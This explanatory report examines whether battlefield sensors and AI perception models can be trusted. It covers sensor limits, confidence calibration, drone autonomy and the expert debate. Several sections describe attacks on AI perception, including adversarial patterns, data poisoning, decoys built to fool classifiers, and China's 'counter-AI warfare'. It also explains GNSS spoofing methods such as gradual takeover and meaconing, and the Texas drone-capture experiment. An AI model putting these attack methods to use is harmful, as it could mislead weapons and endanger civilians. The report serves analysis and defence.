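# Can sensors and AI perception of a battle site be trusted, and what if they have been hacked or spoofed?

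## How machines observe a battle site and where errors enter

Armed forces learn much of what they know about a battle site through remote sensing, which means measuring a place from a distance by camera, thermal imager, radar, laser or radio receiver. Commanders use the results to find enemy vehicles and positions, aim weapons and estimate what an attack hit. Human analysts once did nearly all the interpretation, but much of the initial interpretation is now done by perception models, which are programs, usually trained neural networks, that turn sensor data into named objects and positions. A commander may therefore act on a symbol on a map without having seen the place or even a picture of it. Producing that symbol takes many measurements and computations, and every step can fail, with or without enemy interference.

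### From the field to the screen

An army truck is parked beside a row of trees, and a drone circles two kilometres away. Sunlight reflects off the truck's paint, and its warm engine emits infrared radiation. The air absorbs and scatters part of both before they reach the drone's sensors. Koretsky, Nicoll and Taylor, in *A Tutorial on Electro-Optical/Infrared (EO/IR) Theory and Systems*, call the atmosphere the most important influence on what such sensors receive.

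The camera records light as a grid of numbers that does not include the truck's location, so the drone has to compute it. It uses its own position and the time from a satellite navigation receiver, the angle of view from the camera mount, and the height of the ground from a terrain map. At this range, an error of one degree in the angle shifts the computed location sideways by about 35 metres.

A radio link carries the video to a ground station, usually compressed, which removes some detail. On the drone or at the station, a perception model compares patterns in the image with those it learned in training and draws a box labelled "truck". CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, puts the recognition range at about one kilometre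 on average in combat and up to two in optimal conditions. Earlier systems had a range of 300 metres. The truck beside the trees is at the outer limit of the current range.

The next step is sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' measurements into one estimate. Software or staff must decide whether the truck in the video, a radar echo and a radio call from the same square kilometre belong to one object. A wrong match can make two trucks appear as one, or one as two. According to CSIS, Ukraine's Delta system takes in drone feeds, data from the acoustic detection network Zvook, and reports from Griselda, a text-analysis tool that processes group chats and intercepted Russian communications. A database then stores the entry, and an officer reads it on a screen such as that of the US military's Maven Smart System, which RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes as a "single pane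 of glass" over many data sources. The screen shows the truck as a symbol with a time and a coordinate, and usually omits the haze, the camera angle and the doubt about the match.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 500 papers on machines that act in the physical world, and conclude in *Safety in Embodied AI* that mistakes in perception spread and grow in the reasoning and planning that follow. Good components therefore do not guarantee a good picture. The chain has seven steps: sensor, navigation, link, model, fusion, database and reader. If each step is done correctly 97% of the time, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the symbol on the screen is right about 81% of the time.

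### What each sensor measures and misses

A daylight camera measures reflected sunlight. It records shape, colour and texture, which people recognise easily, but it needs light and a clear line of sight, so cloud, smoke, foliage or a net will hide a truck. A single picture also contains no direct measure of distance, so a small model nearby can fill the same pixels as a full-sized truck farther away.

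Thermal imagers record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so they work in the dark. They show the contrast between an object and its surroundings. According to the manufacturer Leonardo DRS, a thermal camera's range depends partly on the target's size, temperature and emissivity (how readily its surface radiates heat), and on the temperature and clutter of the background. A truck that has cooled to the temperature of the grass may be almost invisible in the image. Ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation, so these cameras need lenses of germanium or similar materials, as Tech Briefs explains. For the same reason, a thermal imager cannot show who is sitting behind a windscreen.

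Imaging radar sends out microwaves and measures the part that returns, called the backscatter. EO Handbook's *Imaging Microwave Radars* notes that it works day and night and through cloud. Fine detail requires a long antenna. NASA Earthdata calculates that a satellite radar with a wavelength of about five centimetres would need an antenna some 4,250 metres long to resolve ten metres. Engineers instead use a synthetic aperture, which combines many echoes that a short antenna collects as it moves. At ten-metre resolution, a truck still appears only as a bright dot. Finer modes are available, but they cover less ground.

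Radar images are also easy to misread. Smooth surfaces look black because the pulse bounces away from the antenna, while rough ones look bright. The signal from the top of a tall object can also overlap its neighbours' signals, a distortion NASA calls layover. Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR* explains that short X-band waves return mainly from the top of the tree canopy, while most of the longer L-band signal passes through the upper vegetation and returns from the ground. A truck under trees might therefore affect an L-band image but leave no trace in an X-band one.

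Laser ranging, or lidar, times a pulse of light to a surface and back. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so an echo after one microsecond means a surface 150 metres away. Many thousands of pulses build up a three-dimensional outline. Fog, dust and smoke scatter the light, and dark or mirror-like surfaces return little of it to the sensor. The outline also doesn't show what is inside an object, so a well-made dummy truck has the same outline as a real one.

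Radio interception detects transmissions and shows which direction they come from and sometimes what they contain. It can reveal a headquarters that a roof hides from cameras. But it misses a crew that keeps its radio off, and a transmitter left in a ditch can be mistaken for one in a truck.

The navigation sensors measure the drone, not the truck. A receiver for GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo) times the signals of at least four satellites and solves for three coordinates and its own clock error. The signals are very faint when they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal. They track position by adding up movements, so their errors add up too. A constant error *b* in acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. With *b* at 0.01 metres per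 second squared, that is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A drone without GNSS needs another way to correct its position. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes one method Ukrainians use, which matches camera images of the terrain against a stored map. Changes in the terrain since the map was made can make the resulting position less accurate.

### Four places where a falsehood can enter

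The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines "failure" to include human error, malfunctions, software errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. This list sorts failures by cause, but someone trying to find out what went wrong would find it more useful to sort them by the stage at which the error entered: the scene, the signal, the equipment and data, or the interpretation.

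Errors can enter through the scene itself when somebody arranges it to mislead, even if the sensors measure it accurately. Suppose the crew hides the real truck under a camouflage net and leaves a wooden decoy by the trees with a heater under its bonnet. The camera correctly records the shape of a truck, and the thermal imager correctly records heat under the bonnet.

Interference with the signal takes two forms, jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable, and the operator generally notices the loss. Spoofing feeds the sensor a false signal that it processes as real. For example, a hidden transmitter could make the drone's GNSS receiver compute a position 400 metres too far east. The picture of the truck would still be genuine, but the coordinates recorded for the truck would be those of a farmhouse.

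Equipment and data can be compromised, meaning that someone gains unauthorized control over a sensor, data link, computer, model or database. An intruder on the relay server might replay yesterday's video with today's timestamp, so the screen still shows a truck that left at dawn. Data poisoning is another form of compromise, in which an attacker plants false material in the data that a model learns from or a system draws on, possibly months before anyone flies over the field.

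Interpretation can go wrong without any enemy interference. For example, a model trained only on summer pictures might label a snow-covered hay trailer as a rocket launcher, and a tired analyst might agree because a record from last year lists a rocket battery nearby. RUSI says faulty historical data appears to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians. It classes the strike as a human error, caused by insufficient diligence in the intelligence work. RUSI also judges that AI tools were almost certainly involved in preparing the strike, but this is an inference, and the degree of human oversight remains unclear.

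Some attacks combine a change to the scene with a weakness in the model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a perception model misreads it, often in a way a person would not. A pattern painted on the truck's roof may do this, and an investigator would need to examine both the roof and the software to explain the error.

### Faults and deceptions

Accidental problems, like a loose connector, a dirty lens or a passing cloud, usually produce scattered errors, such as a jump in position, a dropped frame or a label that flickers between "truck" and "bus". Repeating observations and comparing them catches many of these errors. If two sensors each misidentify a truck one time in 20, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together only one time in 400.

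Some faults cause the same error repeatedly. A camera mounted two degrees off errs in the same direction on every flight, and a hundred drones with the same perception model share its blind spots. Ten agreeing reports from such a fleet may provide no more evidence than one.

In a deception, the enemy chooses the error. They can capture a drone, study what it recognises, see which dummies draw fire and build more of those. Li and colleagues define spoofing as the presentation of signals that are false "yet physically plausible", and most automatic checks test for plausibility. A check that rejects a sudden 50-kilometre jump in a receiver's position may accept a false position that drifts away slowly. The wooden truck with the heater passes both the camera and the thermal imager because its builder designed it to fool both, so the figure of one in 400 no longer applies.

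A sensor's good record in bad weather is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against an opponent. The U.S. Department of Defense requires weapons to function against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" and asks for realistic testing to that standard. Such testing is difficult because the testers have to guess what the adversary will think of next.

### Why a confidence score is not the chance of being right

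Perception models usually attach a number to each label, such as "truck, 0.94". The way a model produces this number does not justify concluding that such labels will be wrong six times in a hundred. An operator can easily read it that way because it looks like a probability.

A typical classifier first computes a raw score *z* for every class it knows. A formula called the softmax then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

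*p*(class *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "truck", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "tank". Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the model's confidence in "truck" is 54.6 out of 58.3, or 0.94. Doubling all the raw scores raises that confidence to 0.997 but doesn't change the order of the classes, so the model gets exactly the same images right and wrong as before.

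Because the scores must add up to a fixed total, the model has to divide all its confidence among "truck", "bus" and "tank" even when the object is a hay trailer. Many detectors avoid this by scoring each class separately, but a strange object can still score high in one class. Drones that compare what is in front of them with stored pictures have the same weakness, because the closest match in a field without tanks may be a tractor. An expert quoted by UNN says that such a drone can head for the object that "most closely matches" an image in its memory.

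Engineers call a model calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 are labeled correctly. They can measure this on images for which they have the ground truth, a record of what was actually at the site, and adjust the scores to fit. The adjustment holds for scenes that resemble those images but may fail where the mix of objects differs. For example, a model might flag 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly flag 5 percent of civilian ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, about 95 percent of its flags are correct. In a valley where one truck in a hundred is military, only about 15 percent of the same model's flags are correct.

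Conditions at the front also keep changing. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, and that target-recognition software needs continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy refines its evasion. A calibration done in spring may therefore be inaccurate by autumn. Deception can make it entirely wrong. If the enemy builds wooden trucks and keeps only those that the software scores above 0.9, none of them is real, although a calibrated score that high would mean that at least 90% were.

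### Three degrees of autonomy

The consequences of a false picture of the site depend on whether a person can still stop the weapon. Drones differ widely in this, but public debate tends to treat them as alike.

The pilot of a remotely operated drone flies it from elsewhere and decides on the attack from its video. The pilot must trust that the video is genuine, current and from the place the map indicates, and that he or she has read it correctly. The weak point is the radio link. If jamming cuts it, the attack usually fails and the drone is wasted, but it isn't redirected to another target. CSIS puts the success rate of attacks at around 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. The higher figure counts hits within a "reasonable radius" of the target, and those interviewed included manufacturers, who benefit from a high number. Even if that figure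 is heavily overstated, it explains why both armies want drones that don't need the link.

Some drones can finish an attack after losing contact with their operator. Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, recounts in Salon that in November 2025 a Ukrainian operator selected a probable Russian tank, the connection broke down, and the drone guided itself through the last stage. One Ukrainian module takes over for the final 500 metres. Such an attack can go wrong if the operator chose the wrong target, if the tracker has switched to another object, or if something relevant has changed since, such as a bus pulling up beside the tank, because nobody can call the drone off.

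The U.S. Department of Defense counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the individual target or a "specific target group". This includes munitions that lock on only after launch, if tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen targets in its field of view. That condition is hard to meet with old information. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm sent after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation has since scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks thought to have been part of the formation. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, so the definitions may change.

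A drone that selects its own target meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, searched for enemy radar transmitters and attacked them, relying on a single kind of signal. Russia's V2U, which Just Security dates to February 2025, reportedly uses a camera and onboard AI to choose among objects on the ground. Ukrainian analysts found a small computer for AI software in the wreckage, and according to Salon, the variants recovered in late 2025 no longer carried the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator.

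Other sources are more sceptical. CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield at the time of its study, and Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached the same conclusion after more than a dozen interviews. Wreckage can show what a drone was equipped to do, but not whether its software picked the target on a given flight or found one that somebody had loaded beforehand. The V2U is therefore good evidence that the capability has reached the front, but weaker evidence of how often anyone uses it.

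A drone of this kind depends on its camera, its estimate of its own position, its perception model and the stored examples behind that model. People exercise their judgment before launch, when they choose the search area, the permitted targets and the time limit. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits to either break off the engagement or ask an operator for further input. Without a communications link, the drone can only break off, and it can do that only if its own sensors detect that something is wrong.

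## Four views on how far machine perception can be trusted

A commander deciding whether to let a drone act on its own picture of a site needs to know how reliable that picture is, and specialists disagree. Some hold that machines already observe better than soldiers, or soon will. Others reply that deception improves as fast as sensing. Humanitarian organisations and some engineers accept machine perception as an aid, but want a person to verify its reports before anyone uses force. Many defence officials believe that testing and restrictions on use can make it trustworthy enough for particular tasks. These positions overlap. Two of the most prominent arguments come from a debate about hunting nuclear missiles, so they need care when applied to a truck beside a row of trees.

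### Machines observe better than people

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin claims that robots can behave better than soldiers in war, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. They could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and combine information from more sources than people can in the time available. They would feel neither fear nor anger. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

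His most interesting reason is that a robot can hold its fire when the target's identity is uncertain, because its owner can accept losing it. Suppose a commander regards killing a civilian as nine times as bad as letting an enemy fighter escape. If *p* is the chance that the person in view is a fighter, firing makes sense only when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 9, which means *p* must be above 90 percent. A soldier who waits may be shot first. If that risk makes wrongly holding fire six times as bad, the soldier's threshold drops to 60 percent, while the robot's can stay at 90.

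This argument works even if the robot sees no better than the soldier. But it requires a reliable value of *p*, and a model's confidence score does not provide one, especially when an enemy builds decoys to score high.

Arkin's evidence is mostly about human failings. He cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical behaviour. These findings are serious, but they concern conduct and attitudes rather than perception, since a soldier who mistreats a civilian has usually recognised him as one. Arkin himself listed telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remained, and thought it too early to know whether his project would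 succeed.

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, draws on equipment that armies already used or were developing. Software that searches hours of drone video could alert commanders to civilians they would otherwise miss. The Boomerang system uses microphones to locate the source of gunfire in less than a second, so troops are less likely to shoot back at the wrong building. Robots that scout ahead of a patrol expose fewer people to an ambush, so the patrol can wait before it fires.

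The paper also cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence for the value of precision but weak evidence that machine perception can be trusted, because nobody doubted what the bridge was or where it stood. If a spoofed receiver reports a farmhouse's coordinates as the truck's, a more accurate bomb is more likely to hit the farmhouse. The United States wrote the paper to argue against a ban, and the paper describes many of the benefits as things the technology "could" do.

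The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press apply the argument to objects that their owners try hard to hide. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, they recall that the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors, and it can process their data much faster. Lieber and Press conclude that hiding is harder than ever.

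Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that long-endurance drones provide streams of data rather than the snapshots older systems provided. This can make deception much harder. A wooden truck may pass for a real one in a single photograph, but after two days of continuous video an analyst may notice that nobody has refuelled it or climbed into the cab. Ground sensors can also detect vibration, sound and sometimes radiation from the cargo, which a convincing decoy would have to reproduce too.

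Press also answers sceptics who point out that early AI algorithms were vulnerable to spoofing. He says machine learning is essentially the detection of subtle patterns in noise, and that it will improve with more data and faster processors. The weakness of this answer is that an enemy, unlike noise, adapts to the detector.

Carr and MacDonald, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that improvements in many technologies do not by themselves establish a new era, and asked for much stronger evidence. The study behind the Belfer Center brief relied on geospatial analysis and unclassified models, which can show how much ground sensors could cover but are a poor substitute for a trial against a crew trying to hide. Lieber and Press themselves call finding concealed mobile forces "a major challenge".

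### Deception keeps pace with sensing

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote in *Military Deception* that "technologies of misdirection are winning" over the effort to see everything on the battlefield. Edward Geist developed the theory in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a largely admiring review, sets out the book's two main arguments.

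One view is that information may be unreliable, and more information doesn't fix this. Suppose the video shows a truck by the trees, while an intercepted radio call suggests that it left at dawn. An analyst has to decide which source to discount. More data could help, but may be unreliable too. At some point the analyst has to rely on an assumption from outside the data, which a good deceiver will try to exploit.

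Geist's other argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a map shows *n* contacts and each may be real or a decoy, there are 2ⁿ possible pictures of the enemy. A computer that checks a million pictures a second needs about 18 minutes for 30 contacts and about 36 years for 50. Real programs take shortcuts, but computer scientists know of no shortcut that works quickly in all the hardest cases. More sensors rule out some pictures but also add data that the computer must reconcile.

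Lin accepts the mathematics and adds two qualifications. First, the result holds for the worst cases, which a commander may never meet. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough, and computers can often find one much faster if the designers' simplifying assumptions are correct. An enemy has every reason to create hard cases and break those assumptions, so the qualifications are less reassuring in war than in logistics. Still, the complexity argument is much stronger for a search across a continent than for one field containing three vehicles, while the argument about unreliable data applies equally to both.

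Geist also thinks that AI helps the hider more than the seeker, because the hider can test countermeasures on his own equipment while the seeker must guess what they will be. Ryan and Singer (2025) report a similar argument in *The Future of Deception in War*, which draws on visits to Ukraine. The argument is that an army can use data from its own operations to model its forces and then design false traces of them. They expect deception to target algorithms as well as commanders. In the nuclear debate, the hider's advantage is almost reassuring. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist as arguing that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that protects retaliatory forces and so allows deterrence to hold.

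Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes Chinese military writers' concept of "counter-AI warfare", which targets the data, algorithms and computing power behind an opponent's AI. Attacks on data alter how a vehicle appears to radar, cameras and heat sensors, or insert corrupted examples. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how the model reaches its answer, and attacks on computing power destroy data centres and links or overload them with electromagnetic noise. The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, recommended attacking all three at once. In one Chinese exercise, decoy guns drew fire from an AI-assisted opponent, which exposed the opponent's positions. These writings are good evidence of what China is preparing for, but weaker evidence that it would work against an unfamiliar enemy.

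Experience from Ukraine is more direct, though most of it concerns people. A soldier who served at Pokrovsk writes in War on the Rocks that on 5 January 2025 the command post did not know who held a trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, the soldier pretended over the radio to be in the trench and asked for help. This revealed who held the position, because two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker to search the trench, with a third who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner.

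That soldier later founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The essay nonetheless presents the effect of such tricks on automated classifiers only as a proposal, because outsiders cannot observe what those classifiers decide. It also predicts that any advantage will be short-lived, since an enemy can retrain a model after confirming examples of a fake.

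Cost also limits deception, which may keep pace with sensing technically and still be too expensive to use everywhere. High-end inflatable copies of armoured vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000, according to the essay, whereas a Ukrainian commander says a mass-produced attack drone costs $400 without its sensor and explosive. An army that loses one such decoy to one such drone has made a bad trade, unless the decoy also achieves something like a safe route for real vehicles.

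A successful deception may harm people who are neither the deceiver nor the deceived. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) discusses the possibility that false signals could persuade an enemy that forces are present where there are actually civilians. It notes that the problem is older than AI and that the law on it is unsettled. In practice, the civilians' safety may depend on whether anyone checks the site again before the strike.

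### A person must verify what the machine reports

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects to weapons that strike when their sensors match something to a stored target profile. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. In 2021 the ICRC recommended binding international rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. The rules would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale, and would require that people can supervise them and intervene in time. The ICRC would therefore allow some use of machine perception, but the laws of war require people to verify targets, and it does not want sensors to do this for them.

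Human Rights Watch goes further and campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because telling a civilian from a fighter often depends on recognizing intention. *Losing Humanity* (2012), which it published with Harvard's human rights clinic, gives the example of a frightened mother running after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person may understand the scene at once, while a machine may register only three figures approaching, two of them armed. Better cameras would not solve this problem, because the image is already correct.

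Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives a more technical reason, which is that machine vision works upwards from patterns in the data, while people also reason downwards from what they know of the world. A driver recognises a stop sign half covered by leaves partly because they expect one at that junction. An analyst who sees a truck in fresh snow with no tracks behind it may wonder how it got there, but a detector trained only to find trucks will label it correctly without registering the missing tracks. Cummings therefore favours automation for tasks with little uncertainty, and human judgement where a situation is unfamiliar. However, the expectations that help people interpret a scene also produce the scenario fulfilment that worries Arkin.

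*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares trained models with the older automated systems used in air defence. The older systems caused tragic accidents, but investigators could reconstruct their logic afterwards. Engineers train modern models instead of programming them, and cannot reliably predict how the models will behave in conditions that differ from the training data. Supporters now propose to extend this software from air defence to ground operations and cities, where conditions vary far more. The group acknowledges a serious case for military autonomy and asks for policy to catch up.

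The weakness of this position is that a verifier needs information the machine didn't have. An officer who looks at the same video can correct a wrong label, but he can't tell from the video alone that the receiver supplied a false position or that an intruder is replaying yesterday's recording.

He also needs time to check each target. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that American AI systems mostly help people process data, and that they have significantly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran. If ten officers on a 12-hour shift divide 240 proposed targets among them, they have half an hour for each target. If software raises the number to 1,000, they have about seven minutes for each, and some checks take longer than that.

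Under a strict verification requirement, a drone that has lost its link must abandon the attack unless a person verified the target beforehand and nothing has changed. Supporters of the rule accept losing those attacks, but armies that expect heavy jamming are much less willing to and have looked for some other basis for trust.

### Testing and limits can earn trust

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 assumes that weapons will sometimes fail. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) quotes the directive's stated purpose, which includes guidelines to minimise the "probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to hit. Better testing makes a failure less likely,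 while a small search area and a short time limit reduce the harm if one happens.

Besides realistic testing, the current version, from 2023, requires developers to verify hardware and software and to retest the system after significant changes. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon whose behaviour is well known. The directive differs here from the view that a person should verify each target.

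How much a test can prove depends on how many trials it includes and how closely they resemble combat. If a drone's true error rate were 1 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent trials without attacking a wrong target. Testers who see 300 such trials without an error can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent in those conditions. But the trials provide very little evidence about the error rate against a new type of decoy.

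Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, address that gap. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) sought defences that would work against broad classes of attack instead of one known trick, and a common test bed on which researchers could compare them. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military systems that contain AI and find out how well they hold up in the field. Defense One also recommends protecting records of where data came from, detecting anomalies, keeping safe fallbacks and monitoring models after deployment.

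Red teams produce knowledge that is useful for both defense and attack. Defense One notes that software Chinese firms sell to test their own models can also improve the skills needed to attack someone else's.

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, an Atlantic Council report published in August, Daniels (2026) expects most future US operations to take place with poor communications or none. He argues that the technology is advancing faster than the rules of authority, testing and training that soldiers need to rely on it. His remedies include testing models in battlefield conditions absent from their training, faster feedback from soldiers to manufacturers, and education that leads to "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt".

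Daniels also draws on John Deere and Tesla for lessons on how users come to trust autonomous machines. The comparison is more useful for ordinary faults than for deception, because tractors do not face adversaries trying to fool their sensors. Four companies, including the defence contractor Leidos, supported the report under an agreement that gives the Atlantic Council control over its conclusions.

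### What all four accept

Nobody in this debate claims that machine perception is always right. Arkin does not expect perfection, and Lieber and Press say only that hiding is becoming harder. Nobody recommends giving up remote sensing either. The soldier at Pokrovsk, who argues for deception, learned the result of the false call from a thermal camera. ICRC officials and their allies object to leaving the decision to a sensor, but not to a commander using one to look for civilians.

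Writers also widely agree that people make serious mistakes and that enemies will try to deceive whatever an army relies on. Chinese writers plan to mislead American AI and worry about their own. *PLA Daily* has warned that commanders may become dependent on AI, and it recommends exercises in which they practise overruling bad advice.

Even strong believers in sensing keep some systems independent of outside signals. Press reports that American nuclear delivery systems generally do not depend on such signals, partly because an enemy could manipulate them or use the receiver to get into the system. An expert told him that if enemy nuclear weapons accepted navigation updates in flight, "we'd be in there in a minute". Press calls the American reluctance to rely on outside signals wise.

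### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact, and the answers may differ from one sensor or weapon to another.

1. Can operators notice false signals? If a spoofed receiver usually gives itself away, software can reject its output and the drone can switch to another method of navigation. If it doesn't, a careful analyst may verify a genuine picture of the wrong place.

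2. Does AI recognition survive deception? Press expects more data to favour the seeker, and Geist expects the hider to adapt. The outcome depends on how quickly each side learns, so a single test of one model against one decoy cannot settle it.

3. Can the owner of a system detect a break-in? A decoy is a physical object that somebody may eventually find. An intruder who alters a database may leave nothing visible on the screen, and tests completed before the intrusion offer no protection against it.

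4. Do more sensors help? Ryan and Singer cite a maxim named after R. V. Jones, a British scientific adviser in the Second World War. Deception becomes harder as the victim gains channels of information, but more believable, within limits, as the deceiver controls more of them. Arkin's hope of combining many sources therefore depends on how many the enemy can reach.

5. Is direct observation more accurate? Those who want human verification often assume that a person at the site, or within sight of it, can correct the machine. Arkin's evidence about fear and anger gives some reason for doubt, and a person on the ground may see only one side of the truck.

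6. Do people really check? Arkin's critics, the Pentagon and Chinese military writers all rely on human judgement at some point. If officers under pressure approve nearly everything the software proposes, a rule that requires their approval adds little protection, and it may make the result look more reliable than it is.

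## Can false signals mislead sensors without being noticed?

Researchers have misled real drones and ships with false satellite signals, and a patient attacker can avoid the most obvious warning signs. Most known spoofing in recent wars is much cruder, and crews often notice it. But even after noticing a false signal, a drone's operator still needs another way to locate the drone.

### How a receiver computes its position

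Each GNSS satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time of transmission. A receiver computes its distance from the satellite by subtracting that time from the arrival time on its own clock and multiplying the difference by the speed of light. A signal from 20,000 kilometres overhead takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive, and a timing error of one microsecond changes the computed distance by 300 metres.

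The receiver's clock is always slightly wrong, so the result is a "pseudorange", which is the true distance plus an error that is the same for every satellite:

*ρ*ᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *cδ*

Here *x* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ is the position of satellite *i*, *c* is the speed of light and *δ* is the clock error. Four satellites are enough to solve for the position and clock error. A fifth allows a check, because one false signal will usually be inconsistent with the other four.

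An attacker who imitates all the signals can pass that check. For example, suppose a receiver is on a straight road between two transmitters, A and B. If A's signal arrives one microsecond late and B's one microsecond early, the receiver computes a position 300 metres closer to B. If both arrive one microsecond late, the position stays the same and only the clock is wrong. Similarly, an attacker who controls the arrival times of all the satellite signals can choose the position the receiver computes, and the equations will still be consistent.

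Civil satellite navigation signals are easy to imitate because their format is public and, until recently, none included proof of origin. They are also extremely weak. *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms* gives their received power as around −130 dBm, or about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt.

### Jamming, gradual takeover and rebroadcasting

A crude spoofer first jams the receiver, which loses the satellites, searches for them again and locks onto the stronger false signals. The brief interruption is a warning, but a busy operator may mistake it for an ordinary fault.

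Psiaki and Humphreys describe a gradual takeover in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*. The attacker receives the real signals and transmits copies that match them at the victim's antenna. At first the copies are too weak to affect the receiver. The attacker raises their power until the receiver follows them, then slowly shifts their timing. The receiver never loses its lock, and its pseudoranges (the measured distances to the satellites) remain consistent. This takes much more skill than jamming, and the attacker must know where the victim's antenna is, which is difficult if the victim is a drone in flight.

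Another method, called meaconing, is to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them at higher power. The attacker doesn't need to decrypt the signals, so meaconing can work even against encrypted military ones. In the simplest form of the attack, the victim's receiver computes the position of the attacker's receiving antenna and a time slightly behind the true time. More advanced equipment can delay each satellite's signal separately to produce other positions, but it can't make a signal arrive early.

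Two tests at sea show that false signals are harder to notice when the attacker changes them gradually. In one, false signals made a yacht appear to be travelling at more than 900 knots, 23 kilometres below sea level, on a course that passed beneath Italy and Sicily. The crew noticed easily because their yacht could not exceed 16 knots. In the other, researchers gained control of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean and showed that an attacker can make the false drift look like the effect of slowly changing ocean currents.

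### The Texas drone experiments

In June 2012, a University of Texas team tried to capture its own drone at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone as an unmanned helicopter about 1.5 metres long, typical of those police forces used. Its software combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors. The drone hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the team transmitted false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away.

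The false signals captured the receiver immediately. When the team made the receiver show a drift in one direction, the autopilot flew the drone in the opposite direction to compensate. The altimeter gave only limited protection because the software ignored GPS height but still used GPS vertical speed. A false reading that the drone was rising made it descend sharply.

The team briefly controlled the drone in all three dimensions, with a safety pilot standing by. Sustained control would have been much harder, because an attacker must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment. The researchers also owned the drone, knew where it would hover and attacked only civil GPS. They concluded that it is not difficult to make such a drone crash, but it is difficult to steer it precisely.

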